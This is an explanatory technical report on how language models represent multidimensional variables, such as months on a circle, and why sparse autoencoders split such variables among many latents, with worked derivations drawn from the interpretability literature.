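# Dense and Multidimensional Variables in Language Models and Why Sparse Autoencoders Split Them

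## What are variables, sparse latents and subspaces?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how the model computes with them. Much of the field assumes that each thing a model represents has its own direction in the space of these lists. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for decomposing the lists, are built on this assumption. Some quantities, such as the month of the year, fit it badly, and sparse autoencoders tend to split them into many partial pieces.

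A variable is any quantity that a model may track and whose value an experimenter can change by intervening on the model's internals, such as the month mentioned in a sentence or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer carries one vector of $d$ numbers from the bottom of the stack to the top, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and pointed out that it is simply a sum: the token's initial embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as

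$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention step, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately, and its input $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. An activation vector $x$ is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. In GPT-2 small, $x$ has 768 entries, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). In large models it can have tens of thousands.

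A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes back through another matrix. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling before each read, complicates this a little, but most accounts fold it into the matrices.) Since the stream only adds, one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix to match, without changing what the model computes. Individual entries of the vector, such as the 412th, therefore have no special meaning.

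A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. Its dimension is the number of independent directions among them, so a line through the origin has dimension one and a plane through the origin has dimension two. Each attention head, one of several units that run in parallel within an attention step, often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions. What the head writes to that subspace persists until a later layer removes it.

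### One direction per feature

Suppose a model tracks how much a text is about cats. The simplest way to encode this is to add $f \cdot v$ to the residual stream $x$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and the number $f$ is large for a text full of cats and zero for a text with none. A later layer can recover $f$ with a dot product, which measures how far $x$ extends along a given direction. An experimenter can increase $f$ by adding more of $v$. Interpretability researchers call a property that has such a direction a feature.

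*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations are sums of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a dot product recovers each feature's value. The best vector for reading a feature may differ from the vector used to write it, because other features' directions may overlap with that vector.

The linear representation hypothesis turns this picture into a general claim about language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split its older form into two parts. One part holds that every feature lies along a single line. The other holds that an activation is a sparse sum of features,

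$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where "sparse" means that only a few of the numbers $f_i$ differ from zero for any given token. The parts can come apart: Engels and colleagues attack the one about single lines and keep a version of the sparse sum.

There is decent evidence that models represent variables as directions. In early word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". A better test came from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could recover the board state from the model's activations but a linear readout could not, which looked like a counterexample. Neel Nanda then found that a linear readout works well if it classifies squares as "my colour" or "the opponent's colour" instead of black or white, as he describes in a comment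 published with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Whether an encoding is linear therefore depends on which variable one takes the model to be tracking.

In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They accept the weak version, that some concepts have directions of this kind, but list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do.

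### More directions than dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. Researchers usually use it to plot activations in two dimensions. It returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

That limit matters because a model with a 768-dimensional stream plausibly tracks far more than 768 features. The superposition hypothesis is the proposal that models fit the extra features in by giving up on right angles. A plane is enough to see how. It has room for two perpendicular directions, but one can place three in it, 120 degrees apart:

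$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of these vectors is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If feature 1 is on with strength 1 and the others are off, then $x = v_1$, and its dot products with the three vectors are $1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}$. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into $1, 0, 0$, which are the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both on with strength 1, the ReLU outputs are $\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0$, which identify the right features but at half their strength. If all three are on equally, the vectors cancel, so $x$ and all three outputs are zero. The scheme therefore works as long as the features are rarely on together.

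Elhage, Hume and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks trained to compress made-up features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. With two dimensions and five features that were often active, a network represented the two most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When the features were rarely active, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger runs, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate small shapes, including triangles. The paper also defines a feature's share of a dimension as its squared length divided by the sum of the squared overlaps of all features with that feature's direction. Each feature in a triangle gets $1/(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}) = \tfrac{2}{3}$ of a dimension, so the three features share two dimensions evenly.

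These networks show that superposition can happen, but it is less certain that superposition is the right account of large language models. The main sign of superposition in large language models is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that neurons can do this even in a network that has more dimensions than it needs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

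If activations are sparse sums of many overlapping directions, a suitable algorithm might recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. It rebuilds activations as weighted sums of vectors, and it has more of these vectors than the activation has dimensions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) explains how this design encodes both hypotheses.

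The SAE's encoder takes an activation $x$, a row of $d$ numbers, and computes $c$ numbers from it, with $c$ usually several times $d$. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, which means taking $c$ dot products, and a ReLU then sets the negative results to zero. This gives a row $z$ of activation values, most of them zero if training has gone well. The decoder is a second matrix $D$ with $c$ rows, each a direction in the model's activation space. It multiplies each row by the matching value in $z$ and adds up the results, so the rebuilt activation is $zD = \sum_i z_i D_i$. A latent is the value $z_i$ together with the direction $D_i$. Because ReLU leaves no negative values, a latent can move the rebuilt activation only one way along its direction, so covering both directions along a line takes two latents.

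Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ over a great many activations to make a loss small. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - zD\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \|D_i\|_2 = 1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes the use of latents, with weight $\lambda$. Many SAEs also add constant offsets, which don't affect the argument.

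The natural penalty is L0, the number of latents with a nonzero value. But L0 works poorly for training, because gradient descent relies on the effects of small changes, and changing a value from 3.0 to 2.9 leaves the count the same. The classic SAE therefore uses L1, the sum of the values. If two latents are active with values 3 and 0.5, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Every row of $D$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the values and doubling the length of every direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of this kind on the residual streams of two small models. In automated evaluations, the SAE latents were easier to interpret than PCA directions.

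The L1 penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate latent values. For an activation of length $a$ that lies exactly along one latent's direction, the latent value $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 is at most $k$. Barez and colleagues report that common choices of $k$ run from 32 to 150. BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

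An SAE is trained without labels for variables, so a researcher afterwards reads the passages on which a latent is active and tries to name it. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues found is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token. It does not cover all apostrophes, since other latents respond to those in "we'll" and "don't".

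In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most optimistic answer so far to whether SAEs find directions that are really there. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of well-separated directions, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, no other equally economical set of directions can produce them. They also trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. This is good evidence that much of what SAEs find is stable. It is weaker evidence that each stable latent is a whole variable, since an SAE could in principle find the same fragment of a larger variable every time.

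### Swapping part of an activation

A latent that is active whenever a text mentions March might not affect what the model does with March. To test whether it does, researchers can use an interchange intervention, in which they replace part of an activation with its value on another input and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

A competent model completes "Two months after March is" with "May" and "Four months after October is" with "February". The hypothesis is that some part of the activation at the month's token holds the starting month and nothing else. To test this, an experimenter saves that part from a run on the October prompt, then runs the model on the March prompt and overwrites the same part with the saved value at the chosen layer. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer "December", two months after October. "May" would mean that the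 swap had no effect, and "February" would suggest that it also carried over the number of months, or even the finished answer. The two prompts use different numbers of months so that these cases give different answers.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps, across many pairs of prompts, that produce the predicted output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes only pairs in which the model answers both original prompts correctly, because a swap between two prompts the model gets wrong would be hard to interpret.

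The "part" can be anything that one can cut out and put back. For a set $S$ of SAE latents, the experimenter adds the change in each latent's contribution to the base activation:

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} \left(z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i^{\text{base}}\right) D_i.$$

For a subspace, let $V$ be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. The swap is then

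$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{base}})\,V^{\top}V,$$

which exchanges everything inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone. The subspace may come from PCA, or from distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns it from swaps like the one above. IIA thus puts latents and subspaces on one scale.

### Two coordinates for one month

Engels and colleagues found the months arranged in calendar order around a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If January is at 0 degrees and each month adds 30 degrees, every month has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Neither is enough alone, because March, at 60 degrees, and November, at 300 degrees, have the same cosine. But training pushes an SAE to describe the circle with as few latents as possible. Under the SAE's loss, each additional active latent is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction,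 and under TopK it takes up one of only $k$ places.

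## When is an encoding irreducibly multidimensional?

A month on a circle and a place on a map both take two coordinates. But latitude and longitude are separate variables that describe the same object, and an SAE can encode them separately without losing anything. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition that distinguishes this case from the circle of months.

### Separable features and mixtures

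They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in $d_f$ dimensions to each input in some set. The feature is active on that set, and its sparsity is $s$ if the set has probability $1-s$. For example, a function that spaces integer tokens evenly along a line is a one-dimensional feature, and if 1% of inputs are integers, its sparsity is 0.99. Over a large amount of text, the values of a feature form a cloud of points, and the shape of this cloud determines whether the feature is reducible. To find out, one rotates the cloud, shifts it, and divides the new coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$:

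$$\mathbf{f} \mapsto R\,\mathbf{f} + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}.$$

The feature is separable if some rotation gives $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so that knowing $a$ tells one nothing about $b$. It is a mixture if the cloud consists of two parts that never overlap, and one of them is flat:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad w > 0.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero throughout the flat part. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable or a mixture.

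Every place has both a latitude and a longitude, so the two are not a mixture. They are separable if longitude carries no information about latitude, which is only roughly true of real places. For example, a town at 40 degrees west is probably in Greenland or Brazil, because most of the rest of that meridian is ocean or ice.

A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions, is always separable. Rotating it so that its long and short axes line up with the coordinate axes makes its coordinates uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent.

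Suppose a model uses a one-hot code for seven dog breeds, giving each breed its own perpendicular direction, with a 1 along that direction and 0 along the other six. Let $b$ be the poodle coordinate and $a$ the other six. For every breed except the poodle, $b$ is zero, so the cloud is a mixture. Repeating the split for the other breeds leaves seven single directions that are never on together, which is the kind of structure SAEs assume.

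A circle cannot be split in either way. Its coordinates are dependent, since a cosine of 0.5 means the sine must be 0.87 or −0.87, and rotating the circle does not change this because it gives the same circle. No line contains a part of the circle with positive probability either, because a line meets a circle in at most two points, and two points have probability zero when the data is spread evenly around the circle.

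The separable half of this definition has a precedent in signal processing. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no lower-dimensional independent component. He proves that any vector with a finite covariance splits into irreducible parts in essentially one way, except for its Gaussian part. That part has no unique split because the coordinates of a round Gaussian cloud are independent after every rotation.

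Theis, however, allows any invertible matrix, while Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. The difference matters if a model represents two independent variables along directions that are not quite perpendicular, as one would expect under superposition. A square cloud of points then becomes a parallelogram, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The rotation-only rule therefore counts this pair of variables as irreducible, which seems wrong.

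### Two indices

The exact definition has a more basic problem. The seven weekdays are isolated points, and a line through Monday and Tuesday holds two sevenths of them, so the weekday circle is strictly a mixture. If we add a little noise in every direction, no line holds any probability, and even the dog breeds stop being a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the two yes-or-no conditions with two numbers.

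The separability index is the least mutual information between the two groups of coordinates, over all rotations and all ways of dividing them:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is the number of bits one learns about $b$ from $a$. It is zero for the Gaussian cloud. For seven equally common weekdays, the best rotation lines up one axis with one of the points. The coordinate along that axis takes four values, one for a single day and three for two days each. The other coordinate identifies the day and therefore determines the first, so the index equals the entropy of those four values, 1.95 bits. With real data in two dimensions, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles and estimate the information by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. They take values of 0.5 bits or more as a sign that a feature is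 probably not separable.

The $\epsilon$-mixture index measures how much of the cloud one can fit into a thin flat slice:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\!\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2\big]}\right).$$

Each choice of $\mathbf{v}$ and $c$ defines a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface. The square root is the cloud's typical distance from that surface, and the index is the largest share of points, over all choices of $\mathbf{v}$ and $c$, that lie within $\epsilon$ times this distance of the surface. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the seven dog breeds score 6/7, or 86%, because all but one have a poodle coordinate of zero. Seven exact weekdays score 29%, an evenly filled circle about 22%, and a Gaussian cloud 8%. The Gaussian looks the least like a mixture of these examples, so the separability index is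 needed to rule it out as irreducible.

A high $S$ together with a low $M_\epsilon$ suggests an irreducible feature, but neither index has a natural cut-off. Engels and colleagues tested two synthetic point clouds and took a mixture index of 36% as evidence of a mixture and 18% as evidence against one. They acknowledge that the "degree" of reducibility may be subjective. The indices seem more useful for ranking candidate features, as Engels and colleagues did with GPT-2, than for deciding whether a single feature is irreducible.

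### What the statistics leave out

Both indices are computed from a set of activations, so they depend on the text as well as the model. If the documents mention only Mondays and Thursdays, the same model's weekday representations form two points on a line instead of a circle.

They also don't show how later layers use the cloud. Suppose a model used the month only to decide whether a scene in the northern hemisphere is likely to be cold. It would need only one coordinate of the circle, running from January to July. The feature would still be irreducible, even though the model used only one of its dimensions.

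In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a definition that avoids this. A subspace is a representation space for a chosen set of prompts if swapping the activations in that subspace between any two of the prompts (an interchange intervention) always swaps the model's answers too. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension.

This definition comes much closer to capturing what the model uses. But someone has to choose the prompts first, so it can't guide a search for unknown variables. Engels and colleagues therefore kept the statistical definition and ran separate interventions on weekdays and months.

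### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues adapt the superposition hypothesis to such features. In the sparse sum of directions, they replace each number by a short vector and each direction by a matrix:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{f}_i.$$

Each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible feature, and $V_i$ maps it into a subspace of the residual stream. The subspaces must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small $\delta$. The features must also be independent of one another on the inputs where they are active together.

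The independence condition does more work than the change from vectors to matrices. Without it, a circle poses no difficulty for the older hypothesis. One can write

$$x = v_1\cos\theta + v_2\sin\theta$$

and call the cosine and the sine two features. But any other pair of axes in the same plane would do equally well, so this description is available without being special. The new hypothesis excludes it because a cosine and a sine of the same angle are not independent, and the whole plane becomes the unit.

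Such units take up more room. A standard result on high-dimensional geometry, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees space for $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ nearly perpendicular directions in $d$ dimensions, where $C$ is a constant. For subspaces of up to $d_{\max}$ dimensions, Engels and colleagues prove a guarantee of

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\,e^{C(d/d_{\max}^2)\,\delta^2}.$$

Going from lines to planes therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value. The paper infers that models should use several dimensions only for variables that need them, and then as few as possible. That is plausible, but the formula is a lower bound, and the upper bound the paper proves is exponentially larger. The formula also assumes that every feature has the maximum dimension. A model with a few circles among many thousands of single directions might lose very little capacity to them.

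### Is a circle linear?

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They later changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear", because a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear in the sense that matters most for interpretability.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal set of research notes, Chris Olah argued for using "linear" in the mathematical sense, in which features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. He wrote that his team's earlier statement of the linear representation hypothesis had conflated this claim with the claim that features are one-dimensional. In his view, most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board".

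Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, put both requirements into one formula:

$$x = \sum_f \rho_f\, v_f, \qquad \rho_f \geq 0, \quad \|v_f\|_2 = 1.$$

The number $\rho_f$ gives the intensity of feature $f$. The unit vector $v_f$ gives its value and can point anywhere in that feature's subspace. For a month feature, $v_f$ rotates as the month advances, and $\rho_f$ grows with how strongly the text is about a month. Each month is a ray from the origin, so changing the month requires changing the angle. The circles in GPT-2 look roughly like this. According to Engels and colleagues, the leading principal component is usually an intensity direction, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than to a ring.

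A circle is also easy to read with linear operations. The dot product of each month with March's direction is 1 for March, 0.87 for February and April, and less for the rest, so a single neuron with a threshold of 0.9 can detect March. But no linear readout can recover the month's number from 1 to 12, because the projection onto any direction rises and falls once per turn, while the number climbs steadily and then drops from 12 to 1.

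Anthropic's note suggests continuity as a reason to treat the circle as a single feature, rather than as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features with a ray for each point. For example, it would be some evidence if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar check on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In the plane of the weekday circle, the early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. The statistical definition doesn't require these shifts, but they are hard to explain if the model has seven unrelated weekday features.

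Small recurrent networks, which carry a single state vector from token to token, can learn an encoding that really is non-linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries in the state, stored the symbol at each position at a different order of magnitude. The size of a vector therefore encodes the symbol's position rather than how strongly it is present, so scaling the vector changes its meaning.

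Swapping the linear subspaces learned for individual positions almost never worked in these networks, while adjusting the scale worked 83% to 87% of the time. With 1,024 entries, swapping the subspaces worked every time. Csordás and colleagues thus have a counterexample to the claim that all encodings are linear, but it comes from tiny, low-capacity networks that are not transformers.

### One number, several dimensions

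Curvature is a separate matter. A variable's feature manifold is the curve or surface on which its encodings lie. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. For a straight line, both are one. A circle has ambient dimension two but intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it.

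A quantity with a beginning and an end, such as the year, would fit on a straight line, so it is less obvious why a model should bend it. Modell and colleagues point to what later layers can read. Along a straight line, every linear readout of a quantity $z$ only rises or only falls. Suppose the model stores $z$ and $z^2$ as two coordinates. A linear readout can now compute

$$2z_0 z - z^2 = z_0^2 - (z - z_0)^2,$$

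which peaks at $z = z_0$. A layer can therefore respond most strongly to years around 1945, or around any other year, with one dot product. The curve $(z, z^2)$ is a parabola, with intrinsic dimension one and ambient dimension two, and adding $z^3$ makes it three. The gain is in the range of functions that a linear step can compute.

The twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small seem to lie on a curve of this sort. When Modell and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions, the years formed a single winding curve, and a year's position along it matched its date with a rank correlation above 0.99. In the same kind of plot, the weekday and month loops of Mistral 7B bend out of the plane. The flat circle is therefore an idealisation, and a two-dimensional plot hides the bending.

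*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicts this count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A curve can rise steadily along one direction while it bends in five others, and the probe picks up only the steady rise, so its high $R^2$ doesn't show that the encoding is one-dimensional.

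Gurnee and colleagues explain the six dimensions as a compromise. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a single ray, either the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, or neighbouring counts would be so close that noise would blur them. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it removes most differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid the problem but use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish.

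The compromise produces a ripple in how similar the vectors are to one another. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ripple without a language model by placing 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, having each attract its nearest neighbours and repel the rest, and letting them settle.

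Earlier work had seemed to suggest that models encode numbers along single directions. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper and pushed the activations along one learned direction. As they pushed further, the answer moved from 1902 to 1929, 1932 and 1941. Pushing the other way gave 1887 and 1882, then a jump to 1619.

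Changing a model's answer by editing along one line doesn't show that the model stores birth years on a line. A straight encoding would allow such an edit, but a gently curved one in several dimensions could too. Heinzerling and Inui tried six leading directions, and five of them moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year in step with the edit, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.98. Across six properties, including population and latitude, nearly all the information that a linear method could extract lay in two to six dimensions. They also use "direction" to mean a low-dimensional subspace of any size.

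## Why does a sparsity penalty split one variable among many latents?

If the seven weekdays are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$, more than one SAE dictionary can reconstruct them without error. The sparsity penalty then determines which of these dictionaries has the lowest loss.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

One dictionary has four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, because each latent can only add in its own direction. Monday activates only the rightward latent, at a value of 1. Tuesday, at 51.4 degrees, activates the rightward latent at 0.62 and the upward one at 0.78. The other five days also activate two latents each, so the average number of active latents is $(1 + 6 \cdot 2)/7 = 1.86$. The values add up to 1 for Monday, 1.41 for Tuesday and Sunday, 1.20 for Wednesday and Saturday, and 1.33 for Thursday and Friday, so the average L1 is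 1.27.

A second dictionary has seven latents, each pointing at a different day. Each day activates one latent with a value of 1, so L0 and L1 are both 1. Since both dictionaries reconstruct the days exactly, the one with seven latents has the lower loss, by $0.27\lambda$ under L1 and $0.86\lambda$ under L0. Its three extra latents add nothing to the loss because both penalties depend only on the latents active on a given token.

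The encoder needs a constant offset to make this work. The directions for Monday and Tuesday have a dot product of 0.62, so a latent that only took the dot product with Monday's direction would also be active on Tuesday. If the encoder multiplies the dot product by 2.66 and then subtracts 1.66, the result is 1 on Monday, 0 on Tuesday and Sunday, and negative on the other days. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero.

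The L1 is at least 1 for any dictionary here, because the SAE reaches a point at distance 1 by adding up steps, and their total length cannot be less than the distance they cover. The total equals that distance only if every step points straight at the target. Dorrell (2026) generalizes this argument in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. If a data point activates two latents with different directions, a single latent aimed at the point would reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1. With unlimited latents, the dictionary with the lowest L1 therefore has one latent for every ray that contains data.

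Engels and colleagues had already made a version of this argument for L0. They expected SAEs to learn many directions in the plane of a two-dimensional irreducible feature, because a dictionary with only two directions would need both active to reconstruct it.

### Cutting the circle finer

The weekdays lie on seven rays, so splitting them further gains nothing. A continuous circle has no such end point. Suppose that a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions, with an angle of $\delta = 2\pi/n$ between neighbours. The cheapest exact code for a point at angle $\varphi$ past direction $D_1$ uses $D_1$ and the next direction, $D_2$:

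$$x = \frac{\sin(\delta-\varphi)}{\sin\delta}\,D_1 + \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}\,D_2.$$

The two values add up to $\cos(\varphi - \delta/2)/\cos(\delta/2)$, which is 1 at either direction and largest halfway between them. Averaging over $\varphi$ from 0 to $\delta$ gives

$$\text{mean L1} = \frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Directions $n$ | Mean L1 of the exact code | Mean squared error with one active latent |
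|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

For a large number of directions $n$, the mean L1 exceeds 1 by about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$. Doubling $n$ therefore cuts the excess to about a quarter, but the excess stays above zero for any finite $n$.

The exact code uses two latents almost everywhere, however many directions there are, so L0 favors a finer cut only if the SAE may make small errors. If only the nearest of the $n$ directions is active, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \sin(2\pi/n)/(4\pi/n)$ (last column of the table). Under an L0 penalty, dropping the second latent lowers the total loss once this error is smaller than $\lambda$. Under TopK, dropping it frees one of the $k$ places for another variable. Finer cuts help in both cases because they reduce the error from using a single latent.

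Dorrell also shows that, under the L1 loss in this report's first section, one more latent could lower the loss if some activation is more than $\lambda/2$ from its reconstruction. On a circle with $n$ directions, the L1 penalty leaves an error of up to $(\lambda/2)/\cos(\pi/n)$ between neighbours. This exceeds $\lambda/2$ for every finite $n$, so in theory the splitting never stops. It does stop when the data lies along only a few rays. A dictionary with 30 latents, trained on points along the four arms of a cross, used only four of them.

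Because the penalty creates the incentive to split, a split variable in an SAE is weak evidence of how the model organises that variable. Dorrell shows that ordinary categories split too. Suppose a model has one direction for dogs and another for labradors. The second is active only when the first is, and an optimal dictionary cannot keep such a pair unless the two directions coincide. Otherwise, it replaces them with mutually exclusive categories, such as labradors and other dogs.

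A network can also divide a circle among discrete units without an SAE. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson describe a small network that had to compress and reconstruct many features arranged around a circle. The network represented the circle with discrete units, though they suspected that this was partly due to a failure of training. Vision models similarly contain about ten neurons that each respond to curves within a certain range of orientations.

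The calculations above also assume that the SAE finds the code with the lowest sparsity penalty for every point, but a ReLU encoder cannot always compute that code. With eight directions, for example, we could set each latent to be 1 at its own direction and 0 at its neighbours. The reconstructions of points halfway between two neighbouring directions would then be 37% too long. Training has to find a compromise, so we need to test whether the incentive to split holds in trained SAEs.

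### Competition for latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle and each latent was active on its own arc. The loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

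When an SAE is trained on a language model, each latent that refines the weekday circle is unavailable for one of the model's many other features. In 2024 Anthropic reported that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude, the model it was trained on, could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Anthropic inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE, most of them very rare.

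Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss then splits into one term per feature:

$$E[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss when it is active. If each feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, its first latent does all the work and a second adds nothing. The best plan is to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. (Peng and colleagues prove a related result, that a dictionary too small for all the directions in the data can still recover the most common ones.)

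A manifold can keep using more latents. The model assumes that frequencies and losses follow power laws,

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}.$$

A large $\alpha$ means that frequency drops quickly from common features to rare ones. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly, so that there is still something to gain from the thousandth latent. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

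$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha > \beta$, then $\gamma > 1$, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is finite. The most common features then take fixed shares of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features that receive at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the most common feature takes about 30% of the latents, and a dictionary ten times as large has latents for only 5.4 times as many features.

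A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE trained on data where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ much smaller. With 100 million latents, the SAE represented about 3 million features, so around 97% of its latents went to the manifold.

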